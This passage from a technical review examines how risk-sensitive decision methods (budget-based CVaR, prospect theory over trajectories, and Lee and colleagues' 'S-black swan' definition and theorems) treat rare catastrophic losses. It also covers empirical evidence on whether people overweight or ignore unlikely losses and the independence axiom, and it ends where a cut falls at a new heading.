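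Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz extend the method to a wider family of valuations by adding two variables, the reward accumulated so far and the current discount factor. For entropic risk, the discount factor alone is enough.

The budget method can be hard to use in learning algorithms because the agent gets no feedback until the end, when it finds out how far its total loss exceeded the threshold. Another problem is that a value of zero for every state and budget satisfies the Bellman equation, since every intermediate reward is zero. Muni and colleagues prove that this is the only bounded solution, although the true value function is unbounded. An algorithm restricted to bounded functions therefore converges to this uninformative solution.

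Their remedy is to charge the agent for the excess as it builds up. The charge at each step is

max(ℓ − b, 0) − max(−b, 0)

which is the amount that the new loss adds to the excess. Suppose the budget is 10, there is no discounting, and the agent loses 6 three times. The older method charges it 8 at the end. The new one charges it 0, then 2, then 6. The total is the same, but the agent learns earlier which losses matter.

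With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the new value function is bounded. Repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting point, and budgets outside a finite range can be ignored. Muni and colleagues divide that range into a grid. Catastrophic losses make the grid large, because the range has to cover the largest possible discounted loss. If the agent can lose 50,000 per step and γ = 0.99, the largest discounted loss is 5 million, so a uniform grid with a spacing of 1 needs at least 5 million budgets for every state.

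### The limits of tracking a risk level

Other researchers tried to avoid large budgets by tracking a risk level between 0 and 1. They treated CVaR as a game against an opponent who changes the probabilities. If the opponent doubles the probability of a next state, the risk level in that state also doubles, which leaves the opponent less power later. They hoped that a single policy, defined on states and risk levels, would be optimal for every starting α.

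Godbout and Durand prove that no such policy exists in general, at least if it has to be deterministic. In their example, a coin flip leads either to a state with three possible actions or to one with no choice. In the state with three actions, the second action is best if the agent started from α = 0.25, the third if it started from 0.5, and the first if it started from 0.75. But the agent reaches that state with a risk level of 0.5 in all three cases, so a single policy would have to take three different actions in the same situation.

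The method can also rate a policy too favourably. In the same example with α = 0.5, it recommends a policy that takes action 2 at risk levels up to 0.5 and action 1 above that. The agent reaches the state at risk level 0.5, so it takes action 2. The worst case for action 2 puts all the probability on reaching that state, which would raise the risk level there to 1. At that level the policy takes action 1, so the calculation never tests action 2 against its worst case.

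Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. The budget method of Muni and colleagues can still cover every α in one run because each α has its own best starting budget. The impossibility proof applies only to policies that track a risk level, so it doesn't conflict with this.

### Prospect theory over whole trajectories

In *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) use a static valuation, which treats each policy as a single gamble over the final outcomes. They give an algorithm for finding the policy with the highest prospect-theory value.

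The main example is a coupon that can be used for one of two bets. The safe bet has a 95% chance of paying €20. The risky bet costs €5 and leads to a net gain of €50 with probability 0.51, no change with probability 0.05 and a loss of €5 with probability 0.44. A risk-neutral agent takes the risky bet because its expected value is €23.30, compared with €19 for the safe bet. Prospect theory favours the safe bet, which it values at 11.07, compared with 10.19 for the risky one.

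With two coupons, a risk-neutral agent takes the risky bet twice. Under prospect theory the best plan is to take each bet once, for a value of 21.99, compared with 21.79 for two safe bets and 21.18 for two risky ones. (The calculation ranks losses from the smallest upwards. Ranking them from the worst, as the paper's own definition requires, changes 10.19 to 9.45, 21.99 to 21.89 and 21.18 to 20.49, but the preferences stay the same.)

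The order of the bets matters if the agent can't commit to a plan. If it measures gains and losses afresh after the first bet, it will use its last coupon on the safe bet, whatever it planned. A sophisticated agent, which foresees this, therefore has to take the risky bet first if it wants one of each.

The best policy may also have to be random. In another of the paper's examples, the agent reaches a choice with probability 5/6 and otherwise gets nothing. It can take 2 for certain, or a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. With the Tversky-Kahneman parameters, always taking the sure gain and always gambling are each worth about 1.17, while gambling 30% of the time is worth about 1.25. Mixing yields the prize of 5 less often than always gambling does, which increases the prize's weight ratio from 2.0 to 3.7.

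Random choice between the policies also changes the result in the original test case. With Tversky-Kahneman weights and losses at face value, the agent is indifferent between the two policies when L is about 13,800, where both have a value of 1. If it runs policy B 5% of the time and pays the sure cost of 1 otherwise, the value falls to 0.976, a smaller loss than under either policy alone. The weighting function is steep near 1 as well as near 0, so reducing the probability of paying from 1 to 0.95 lowers its weight from 1 to 0.85, while the catastrophe adds only 0.127. The agent prefers to run policy B with at least a small probability until L reaches about 20,000.

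Brihaye and colleagues prove that when the payoff depends only on which final state the agent reaches, the agent may need to randomize but never needs to remember its history. They extend this result to long-run average rewards. Their algorithm first computes which combinations of outcome probabilities the agent can achieve. These combinations form a flat-sided shape, which the algorithm searches with a fine grid.

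The running time is at most exponential in the size of the input, so the problem is in the complexity class EXPTIME. If the number of different outcomes, the largest utility and the required precision are fixed, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP. The bound is less useful for catastrophic losses because it grows with the largest absolute utility. Multiplying that utility by 10 multiplies the bound by 100^k, where k is the number of outcomes. Like Ramasubramanian and colleagues, Brihaye and colleagues assume weighting functions with a limited slope. This rules out the Tversky-Kahneman functions in their own examples, unless one modifies those functions near zero, where they determine the weight of a rare catastrophe.

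## A formal definition of catastrophes that are perceived as impossible

Most of the valuations so far give a rare catastrophe more weight than its probability, but a weighting function that stays flat near zero gives it no weight. The agent then never gives up reward to avoid the catastrophe, as under VaR. Lee and colleagues use this kind of neglect to explain why disasters surprise people even when the world hasn't changed. They argue that people treat a small probability as zero and also underestimate the loss.

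Lee and colleagues call a catastrophe that is perceived as impossible an S-black swan, where the S stands for "spatial", the word used in their conference abstract. The idea is sound and describes a failure that prospect theory's usual weighting functions can't produce. The mathematics is less reliable. Of the five theorems, Theorems 2 and 5 are wrong as stated, and the bound in Theorem 4 is often vacuous.

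### Taleb's black swan

The term "Black Swan" comes from Nassim Taleb's book *The Black Swan* (2007). After millions of sightings, people in the Old World believed that all swans were white, until Europeans reached Australia and saw a black one. In the prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb gives a Black Swan three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and people explain it afterwards as if it had been predictable. Taleb adds that it is "not an objective phenomenon". For example, the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators.

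Other writers use the term differently. The Alignment Forum's *black swans* page applies it to events that are hard to predict but not necessarily improbable. Lee and colleagues count the Covid-19 pandemic as an example, although Vermeulen (2025) reports in *The black swan paradox* that Taleb rejected that label.

Like Taleb's black swan, an S-black swan depends on the observer, so the same event may qualify for one person and not for another. But the definition omits Taleb's requirement that people explain the event after the fact, and it covers only losses, whereas Taleb also includes successes such as the spread of a religion. It also assumes that the event has a definite true probability.

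The main example in Lee and colleagues is the 2008 collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers. They argue that only investors' perception of the bank changed in the last 72 hours. This is a doubtful example of an unchanging world, since a bank can fail because its lenders lose confidence. Their case of Victor Prather fits better. In May 1961, Prather went up to 113,720 feet in a balloon to test a space suit. After landing in the sea, he opened the helmet's faceplate to breathe fresh air, then slipped into the water while attaching to a rescue line. The suit filled with water and he drowned. The danger had been there throughout, but the planners had treated the faceplate as a minor detail.

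Whether a world counts as changing or unchanging also depends on the period considered. Lee and colleagues prove that every black swan counts as an S-black swan over some time interval, which can be as short as a single step.

### True, perceived and estimated MDPs

The theory uses three MDPs with the same states and actions:

- The ground MDP is the real world, with its true rewards and probabilities.
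- The human MDP is the world as the agent perceives it. A value function u distorts the rewards and a weighting function w distorts the visitation probabilities.
- The human-estimation MDP is the agent's estimate of the human MDP, based on the data it has collected.

The agent can therefore make two kinds of error, estimation error and perception error, and more data reduces only the first. Similarly, if a thermometer reads two degrees too low, taking more readings will not correct the average.

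All three MDPs can share the same states even when the agent has never thought of a danger, because Lee and colleagues add the missing state to the agent's model and give it a probability of zero. An unknown danger then has the same effect on the agent's decisions as a known one that it considers impossible.

The definition distorts visitation probabilities because its basic event is a state-action pair. Errors in transition probabilities still matter because they accumulate into errors in visitation probabilities. By Lemma 2 of the paper, they can grow by a factor of up to 9,900 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The proof leaves out the normalising factor 1 − γ, and including it reduces the limit to 99.

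### The definition

Definition 4 uses order statistics. One lists all the state-action pairs from the least visited to the most visited, so that P₁ is the smallest visitation probability, P₂ the next smallest and so on. Given two constants C and ε, the pair with rank k is an S-black swan if it meets both of these conditions:

- High risk: its true loss exceeds its perceived loss by more than C.
- Rare: 0 < Pₖ < ε, but w(P₁ + … + Pₖ) = w(P₁ + … + Pₖ₋₁).

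In the second condition, adding the pair's probability to the running total doesn't change w, so the pair has a perceived probability of zero.

Suppose a delivery drone has four state-action pairs. The agent's weighting function is 0 for probabilities up to 0.001, 1 from 0.999 upwards, and linear in between. For a loss of size L, the agent uses Tversky and Kahneman's value function, 2.25 × L^0.88.

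| State and action | Loss | Visitation probability | Running total | w of the total | Perceived probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failed, glide | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 |
| Battery low, land | 10 | 0.009999 | 0.01 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| Windy, wait | 2 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.1994 | 0.1904 |
| Clear, fly | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8006 |

The agent perceives the loss of 1,000,000 as about 429,000, so it understates the loss by about 571,000. Engine failure is an S-black swan with C = 100,000 and ε = 0.001. It accounts for 44% of the drone's true average loss and none of the perceived loss. In the original test case, an agent with this weighting function has no critical loss.

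The high-risk condition has little effect on the agent's decisions, because the perceived size of a loss can't affect them if the agent gives the event a probability of zero. An agent that treats engine failure as impossible will fly just as recklessly even if it values every loss correctly, but under Definition 4 it then has no S-black swans. Slides for a talk by Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), *A Hypothesis on Black Swan in Unchanging Environments*, even count this as a "safe perception", because the agent never understates a loss by more than C.

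### Flat stretches and sorting

The rare condition requires w to be exactly flat over some range. Prelec's function and the Tversky-Kahneman function with its usual parameters are strictly increasing, so they never produce an S-black swan. Even with α = 2, Prelec's function gives a one-in-a-million loss a tiny but nonzero weight.

The paper's Definition 2 would exclude S-black swans if read strictly. For losses, it requires the slope of w to increase from zero up to the point b where w crosses the diagonal, and to decrease after that. A strictly increasing slope can't stay at zero, so "increasing" has to allow stretches where the slope is constant. The drone's function meets the definition only if such stretches are allowed.

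*Position* (Jin and Lee, 2025) uses a looser description, in which the agent either gives the event a near-zero probability or underestimates the loss. This would include Prelec's function with α = 2 and the agent that values losses correctly but ignores their probability.

Another problem is that Definition 4 sorts the pairs by how often the agent visits them, while Definition 5, the version for continuous states and actions, sorts them by reward, worst first. The two orders are the same for the drone because its worst pairs are also its rarest.

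The two orderings give different results if the programmer describes ordinary flying in more detail. Suppose "clear, fly" becomes 10 million pairs for slightly different weather, each with a visitation probability of 0.00000008, which makes them all rarer than engine failure. Under Definition 4, the running total reaches 0.8 before it gets to engine failure. Because w is no longer flat there, the agent perceives the failure at almost its true probability, and some of the harmless weather falls in the flat stretch instead. If the pairs are sorted by reward, engine failure still comes first and the agent still ignores it.

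Sorting by reward can also make the agent account for an event that it would otherwise ignore. If the drone had an even worse outcome with a visitation probability of 0.01, engine failure would come after that outcome in the list and fall beyond the flat stretch.

Rank-dependent theories sort by outcome, so Definition 5 is closer to the theory the paper builds on. The formula for the perceived value of a policy mixes sorting by outcome with sorting by probability. It pairs the worst reward with the smallest probability, even if they belong to different state-action pairs. If an agent loses 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1, and w(p) = p, the formula gives an expected loss of 1 instead of the correct value of 9.

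### The insurance example

Lee and colleagues introduce prospect theory with the earlier insurance example, in which a premium of 15 covers a 1% chance of losing 1,000. If losses are taken at face value, a buyer must give that risk a weight of at least 0.015 for the insurance to be worth buying. The Tversky-Kahneman weighting function gives it 0.040, which is enough even after Tversky and Kahneman's value function raises the required weight to about 0.025.

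But Definition 2 makes the agent underweight rare losses. Since the slope of w increases up to b, w(p) can't exceed p below b, so the 1% risk gets a weight of at most 0.01. The value function also shrinks large losses relative to small ones, so an agent that fits the definition refuses the insurance unless b is below 0.01.

The example and the definition therefore describe opposite errors. Relative to expected value, the buyer in the example overweights a rare loss, while the agent in the definition underweights it. Lee and colleagues present Definition 2 as a formal version of prospect theory's main findings, in which people overweight rare gains and underweight rare losses. But Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people overweight both.

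### When misperception changes the best policy

Theorems 1 to 3 concern whether an agent with distorted perceptions still chooses the best policy. They distort transition probabilities instead of visitation probabilities.

According to Theorem 1, the distortion makes no difference if the agent acts only once. In the paper's model, the reward depends only on the current state and action, so an agent with one step left compares certain amounts. The function u keeps those amounts in the same order, and w has no effect because no outcome is uncertain. Lee and colleagues suggest that a short horizon may reduce the influence of irrationality, though the theorem supports this only for choices without risk. Buying insurance is a single decision, but the paper models it as a two-step process, with the loss arriving at the second step.

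Theorem 3 proves that the best policy can change with three states and two steps, even if the agent perceives rewards correctly. The proof shows that the perceived and true rankings agree for all rewards only if w(p) = p.

For example, in a version of the test case with L = 2,000,000, policy A leads to a state where the agent loses 1. Policy B leads to a catastrophe with a probability of one in a million and otherwise to a state with no loss. The expected losses are 1 and 2, so the agent should choose policy A. But with the drone's weighting function, it perceives policy B as having no loss and chooses B.

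With only two states, the distortion never changes the best policy, however many steps there are (Theorem 2). The agent wants to reach the better state, and because w preserves the order of probabilities, the action most likely to lead there also looks most likely to do so.

This leaves out losses from the actions. The proof sets every reward before the last step to zero, citing an assumption through a broken cross-reference. The theorem fails if those rewards can depend on the action. In the version of the test case above, suppose the agent incurs the loss of 1 immediately instead of moving to a separate state. Then only two states remain, one with the catastrophe and one without. The expected losses are still 1 and 2, and the agent still wrongly chooses policy B.

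The insurance example works the same way. If the customer pays the premium at once, the only states needed are "loss" and "no loss". A risk-neutral customer refuses the insurance, while one with Tversky-Kahneman weights buys it.

At most, the three theorems identify settings where a gap between the perceived and true best policies is impossible and one where it is possible. Lee and colleagues conclude from them that the gap grows with the number of states and the length of the horizon, but the theorems don't show this.

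Jin and Lee restate Theorems 1 and 2 as conditions under which no black swan can occur. They define a black swan as a large robustness gap, the difference in true value between the best policy and the one the agent chooses. This definition measures the harm from the misperception, so an agent can ignore a catastrophe without creating a gap if every policy carries the same risk of it.

The paper's lower bound on the gap contradicts the two-state condition. The bound is the agent's error about the policy it chose, minus both its error about the best policy and the advantage it thinks its choice has. In the two-state test case these are 2, 0 and 1, so the bound is 1, which is also the exact gap. When L is a billion, the gap rises to 999.

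Jin and Lee also argue that black swans are inevitable in any sufficiently rich environment. Their version of Theorem 3 shows that one can construct a perception that leads to disaster, but not that any particular agent perceives the world that way.

### The lower bound on the value gap

Theorem 4 compares the value of a policy in the different MDPs. As the agent gathers more data, its estimate approaches the perceived value, but the perceived value can stay away from the true one. The theorem puts the remaining gap at no less than a constant times

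[(R_max − R_bs) × ε_min − R_bs × ε] × (R_max − R_bs) × C / R_max²

Here R_max is the largest possible loss, R_bs is the loss at which the agent's understatement reaches C, and ε_min is the smallest probability of any S-black swan. Lee and colleagues interpret the formula to mean that the gap grows when the agent understates losses more, when more losses qualify as S-black swans, and when these events are more common.

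A gap is never negative, so the bound is informative only if the square bracket is positive. For the drone, R_bs is about 207,000, and the bracket is

792,600 × 0.000001 − 207,400 × 0.001 ≈ −207

The theorem therefore guarantees only that the gap is larger than a negative number. The bracket would be positive only if the probability of engine failure were above about 0.00026, which is 260 times its actual value. A positive bracket also requires the largest loss to be more than twice R_bs, because ε_min is always below ε. Lee and colleagues say that the bound holds "under specific conditions" but don't state them. Jin and Lee restate the bound as a multiple of ε_min × C, which is always positive, and this hides the fact that the original bound can be negative.

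The proof has other weaknesses. It measures the distance between the agent's perception and a "safe" perception, meaning any choice of u and w that produces no S-black swans. A safe perception can still ignore a catastrophe, as the drone example showed, so this distance isn't the gap between perception and reality. The proof also subtracts an error term, which it assumes without justification is at most a fraction of the main term. If that fraction is 1, the bound is zero.

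An S-black swan doesn't guarantee a gap between true and perceived value. The drone's true average loss is 2.28 per step, but its perceived average loss is 2.74 because the value function more than doubles the small, frequent losses. If engine failure caused a loss of about 1.46 million instead of 1 million, the two averages would be equal, and the agent would value its policy correctly while treating the worst outcome as impossible.

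The intuition behind the theorem is that an agent underestimates the expected loss by pL if it gives no weight to a loss L with probability p but perceives everything else correctly. No amount of data will correct this error if the agent keeps interpreting the data the same way.

### How long until the event happens

Theorem 5 concerns how often people should correct their perceptions. It gives the number of steps t after which the agent has encountered an S-black swan with probability at least δ. The proof treats the steps as independent. If p is the probability of the event at each step, the condition in the theorem becomes

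t ≥ ln(δ/p) / ln(1 − p) + 1

(The paper uses separate lower and upper limits for p but prints the same formula for both. The slides correct this and leave the inequality as it was.)

The formula contains two mistakes. It starts from the probability that the first encounter happens at exactly step t, instead of at or before step t. The last line of the proof also divides by ln(1 − p), which is negative, without reversing the inequality.

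The correct calculation starts from the chance of at least one encounter in t steps, 1 − (1 − p)^t. Setting this to at least δ gives

t ≥ ln(1 − δ) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.000001, the two formulas compare as follows:

| Chance of an encounter, δ | Correct number of steps | Theorem 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,050 | −9.2 million |
| 0.5 | 693,147 | −13.1 million |
| 0.99 | 4.6 million | −13.8 million |
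| 1 | never certain | −13.8 million |

The theorem's minimum number of steps is negative, so every positive number of steps satisfies it. Taken literally, the theorem implies that an agent is certain to meet a one-in-a-million event on its first step. If p is known only to within a range, the safe choice is to put the lowest value into the correct formula, which gives the longest wait.

Lee and colleagues are right that more frequent black swans call for more frequent corrections. But the waiting time is a poor basis for scheduling corrections, because the agent would have to experience the catastrophe before its perception was corrected.

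Their slides advise designers who move a system from training data to the real world to overestimate the probability of dangerous events that never occur in the data. Jin and Lee instead suggest bringing u and w closer to the identity function, so that the agent perceives rewards and probabilities as they are. In the test case, this would give the agent the risk-neutral critical loss of 1,000,000, while overestimating the probability would make it more cautious than a risk-neutral agent.

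Changing the weighting function helps only if the agent's model already gives the catastrophe a positive probability. Since w(0) = 0, even the Prelec and Tversky-Kahneman functions give no weight to an event whose estimated probability is zero. Entropic risk, CVaR and minimax are unaffected by it too. Someone has to add the event to the model before any of these valuations can make the agent avoid it.

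## Whether people overweight rare losses or ignore them

The Tversky-Kahneman and Prelec functions overweight rare losses, while the people Lee and colleagues describe ignore them. Experiments have found both reactions. Kahneman and Tversky anticipated this in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, where they wrote that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted" (quoted in al-Nowaihi and Dhami). They drew their weighting function with a break at each end because they didn't think it behaved regularly there.

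In that version of the theory, people simplify a gamble before weighing its outcomes, sometimes by treating a very improbable event as impossible. al-Nowaihi and Dhami explain that Tversky and Kahneman dropped this step in 1992 because weighting cumulative probabilities required a continuous function. (The requirement isn't absolute, since the weighting function for VaR jumps.) The familiar curve therefore runs smoothly down to zero for theoretical reasons, and nobody had measured it there.

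### Insurance against unlikely losses

In *Disaster Insurance Protection* (1978), the economist Howard Kunreuther and colleagues presented people with losses that differed in size and probability but had the same expected value. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami report that take-up of insurance fell sharply once the probability dropped below a certain point, whether the premium was below, equal to or above the expected loss.

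This design measures the weight ratio almost directly. If the expected loss is 1 and the agent values losses in proportion to their size, the most it will pay for full insurance equals its weight ratio. With Prelec's function and α = 0.65, the ratio is 6.7 for a probability of 1 in 100 and about 30 for 1 in 1,000. Demand should therefore rise as the loss becomes rarer and larger, but demand fell.

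Kunreuther and colleagues suspected that most homeowners in areas prone to floods or earthquakes had never considered how they would recover from one. In the foreword to their book, the economist Kenneth Arrow also put much of the blame on buyers' lack of interest.

Laboratory studies reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) found the same pattern, with people buying more insurance against small losses of moderately high probability than against large, unlikely ones. The paper considers two explanations: people may not protect themselves against risks below some threshold, or they may give large losses less than proportional weight. It is hard to tell these apart from refusals to insure, since an agent with the Wu and Gonzalez exponents can also refuse while overweighting small probabilities.

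McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, asked people to bid real money for insurance against a loss of $4, at probabilities from 0.01 to 0.9. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 0.01, where the bids split into two groups. Some people bid nothing, and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents.

McClelland and colleagues found a similar split when they raised the loss to $40, so saving effort may not fully explain why people ignored a risk worth 4 cents. The split persisted over 50 rounds, but people may have learned little about the risk in that time. If each round carries an independent 1% chance of loss, the chance of seeing no loss in 50 rounds is about 61%.

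The split also appears with larger stakes and smaller probabilities. In the experiment reported in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters left the probability vague, fewer people offered nothing, and those who offered something offered more.

Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) offer an explanation that requires no probability weighting. In *Neglecting Disaster*, they suggest that people maximize expected utility but may not bother to find out the true probability of a rare event because doing so takes effort. That could explain why homeowners ignore flood risk, but not why many people offered nothing in the large-stakes experiment even when they knew the exact probability.

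Outside the laboratory, apparent overweighting may also be a mistake about the probability. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur. Someone who thinks a flood is ten times likelier than it is will buy insurance even if they don't overweight probabilities, so that w(p) = p. In *Risk preferences and risk perceptions in insurance experiments*, Harrison (2024) argues that researchers need theory to interpret insurance behaviour, because unobserved factors may confound the effects they observe.

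### The price of a minute at a red light

Traffic provides evidence at much lower probabilities. al-Nowaihi and Dhami cite a study by Avner Bar-Ilan, who used Israeli data to calculate the risks of running a red light. Doing so saves at most about a minute. The risk of death alone should deter a risk-neutral driver who would lose more than 69.4 days by dying.

That figure is a critical loss, c/p. With c equal to one minute, it implies a probability of death of about 1 in 100,000. If a driver would lose 40 years of life by dying, running the light makes sense only if the driver's decision weight is less than about 1/210 of the true probability.

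al-Nowaihi and Dhami conclude that such drivers ignore or seriously underweight the risk. They give similar examples, including seat belts, which only 10–20% of US motorists wore voluntarily before 1985. But the 1 in 100,000 is an average, and a driver who can see that the junction is empty faces a smaller risk. Drivers may also overrate their own skill. And the people who run red lights are a selected group, so their behaviour doesn't rule out overweighting by the drivers who stop.

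### Described and experienced risks

Whether people appear to overweight a rare event also depends on how they learn about it. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents can read that number on a website. Doctors know it too, but they have also seen many vaccinated children, hardly any of whom had a seizure.

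They tested the difference on 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities of two options. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each one as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before choosing one for a real payoff. Each student faced three of six problems, so each percentage below comes from 25 people.

| Choice | Gambled after reading a description | Gambled after sampling |
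|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |

In the first row, the gamble has an expected loss of 3.2, so a risk-neutral person would take the certain loss of 3. Most of the students who read the description did so, which they could do without overweighting the rare loss. The students who sampled departed from expected value, choosing as though the loss of 32 were less likely than it was.

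Many of the students may never have seen the rare outcome. The median student sampled only 15 times per problem, or about seven times per option, and seven draws miss a 10% event 48% of the time. Across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. For a one-in-a-million loss, the observed frequency after seven draws would almost always be zero, and every weighting function gives a probability of zero a weight of zero.

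*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 data sets, with about 45,000 choices from experience and 31,000 from description. The gap between the two averaged 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when one option was safe, as in the test case, and almost disappeared when both were risky. In 36% of the trials where people decided how much to sample, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes.

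Small samples were the largest cause of the gap but not the only one. When Wulff and colleagues looked only at trials in which the observed frequencies were within 10% of the true probabilities, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data to check.

This still doesn't establish that people underweight the frequencies they observe. Wulff and colleagues also reviewed analyses that estimated weighting functions for decisions from experience, and counted 12 that found underweighting of rare events and 14 that found overweighting. In *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues reanalysed two data sets and ran three new experiments. Once they controlled for sampling biases, they consistently found that people gave rare events more weight when they learned the probabilities from experience than when they read them in a description.

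The experience studies are therefore better evidence about what people fail to observe than about the shape of w. Their definition of rare is also broad. Hertwig and colleagues count any probability up to 0.20 as rare, and the lowest in their experiment was 0.025, which was the probability of a gain.

### A curve that turns down near zero

al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Composite Prospect Theory*, set out to fit overweighting and neglect into one theory. Their composite weighting function joins three pieces of the general Prelec function,

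w(p) = exp(−β × (−ln p)^α)

In the middle piece, α is below 1, so the function overweights fairly small probabilities. In the piece nearest zero, α is above 1, so the ratio of weight to probability falls towards zero as p shrinks. In the piece nearest 1, very likely events get almost the same weight as certain ones. *The Behavioral Economics of Insurance* uses this function to explain why fewer people buy insurance when the probability of a loss falls below some level, even if the expected loss stays fixed.

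The weights near zero are tiny but positive, so an agent with this function has no S-black swans. It has a critical loss at every p, but as p shrinks, that loss eventually grows faster than 1/p, so rare losses can't dominate.

The results depend heavily on where the first two pieces meet. The table uses Prelec's function with α = 0.65 and β = 1 above that point. Below it, α = 2 and β is chosen so that the pieces meet. The parameters are illustrative. The table also sets c = 1 and values each loss at its actual size.

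| Probability p | Risk-neutral | Prelec, no join | Join at 1 in 10,000 | Join at 1 in 1,000 | Join at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 433 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 69 | 69 | 515 | 48,700 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000,000 | 247 | 13,700 | 1.26 million | 35 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 768 | 23 million | 70 billion | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ |

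With the join at 1 in 1,000, the agent is more cautious than a risk-neutral one until the probability of the loss falls to about 1 in 800,000. In the original test case, it is slightly less cautious than a risk-neutral agent. At 1 in 100 million, the loss must be 700 times the risk-neutral critical loss before the agent pays to avoid it.

Weighting each small risk separately made the agent more cautious with the standard functions, but with a composite function it can make the agent less cautious. In the seat-belt example, the chance of a fatal accident over 40,000 car trips is about 0.011. With the join at 1 in 1,000, an agent that weights each trip separately gives the accident a total weight of 0.0022, while one that weights the whole lifetime of driving at once gives it a weight of 0.071.

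Slovic and colleagues suggested that thinking about a lifetime of driving might persuade more people to wear seat belts. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, similarly argue that showing people the cumulative risk of flooding over a longer period could lead more of them to buy flood insurance.

### Extrapolating from 1% to one in a million

The insurance experiments are hard to fit with any single curve, composite or not. At a probability of 0.01, some people ignore the loss and others give it far too much weight. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami acknowledge this split and think more people ignore the risk than overweight it. If they are right, w is flat or nearly flat close to zero for most people, and the rest overweight rare losses in some way.

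Fitting one function to everyone can hide differences between people. Suppose 60% of people give a one-in-a-million loss no weight and 40% give it Prelec's weight of 0.0040. The mean weight is then 0.0016, or 1,600 times the true probability, but the median weight is zero. A researcher could report extreme overweighting from the mean or complete neglect from the median.

It's also unclear how steep the weighting curve is near zero for people who overweight rare losses. *Loss Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function* (Rablen, 2023) assumes that the slope at zero is either zero or infinite, because people tend either to ignore small probabilities or to overweight them massively. But high bids at a probability of 0.01 don't establish that the slope is infinite. Rieger and Wang's cubic function with b = 0 has a slope of only 3 at zero, and an agent using it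 would still bid 2.9 times the expected loss at that probability.

Prelec's function and the three composite functions in the table are identical for probabilities from 1 in 100 up to the start of the third piece, which doesn't affect the test case. An experiment that tests no probability below 1% can't distinguish between them, but the critical loss for a one-in-a-million catastrophe ranges from 247 to 35 billion depending on which function is used.

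## Whether it is rational to depart from expected value for rare losses

How people treat rare losses doesn't show how an agent ought to treat them, because people may be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million catastrophe or to pay a thousand times the expected loss to avoid it. The main arguments for maximizing expected value concern consistency and the results of making the same choice many times. Those who defend giving rare losses extra weight reply that an agent may reasonably care about the spread of its outcomes, and that its probabilities may be wrong.

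### The independence axiom

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, its preferences must be transitive, and a small enough change in probabilities must not reverse a strict preference. The fourth axiom, independence, is the controversial one. If the agent prefers X to Y, it must also prefer X with probability q to Y with probability q when both gambles give Z otherwise.

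The case for independence is that Z never occurs together with X or Y, so it shouldn't affect how the agent compares them. If the agent gets Z, its choice made no difference. Otherwise it gets X or Y, and it prefers X.

Static CVaR violates the independence axiom in the earlier two-accident example, where the agent's preference between a certain loss of 1 and a 0.001 chance of losing 200 reverses when each is mixed with a 0.999 chance of no loss. Rank-dependent valuations also violate it unless w(p) = p.

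Entropic risk satisfies independence because it ranks policies by expected exponential utility. An agent can therefore obey all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still accept a sure loss of 1 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 15. Expected value follows from the axioms only with the further premise that a loss twice as large is exactly twice as bad.

Many people also violate independence in practice. In the Allais paradox, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. People commonly take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. The two choices differ only in an 89% branch shared by both options, which pays $1 million in the first choice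 and nothing in the second, so this pattern violates independence.

Buchak's theory allows someone to prefer the certain million in the first choice and the chance of the larger prize in the second. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, repeat a calculation from Buchak's book with the risk function r(x) = x² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes. The certain million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.9901, while in the second choice the chance of the smaller prize is worth 0.0121 and the chance of the larger one 0.02.

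Many people seem to endorse the Allais choices on reflection. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, describes a 1968 experiment in which about 40% of participants made these choices. When participants compared a written argument for the Allais choices with one for independence, 80% found the argument for the Allais choices more logical, as did 50% in a second version with a more qualitative presentation. This result makes it harder to treat independence as self-evident, although people can endorse a bad argument.

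### Paying to remove an option

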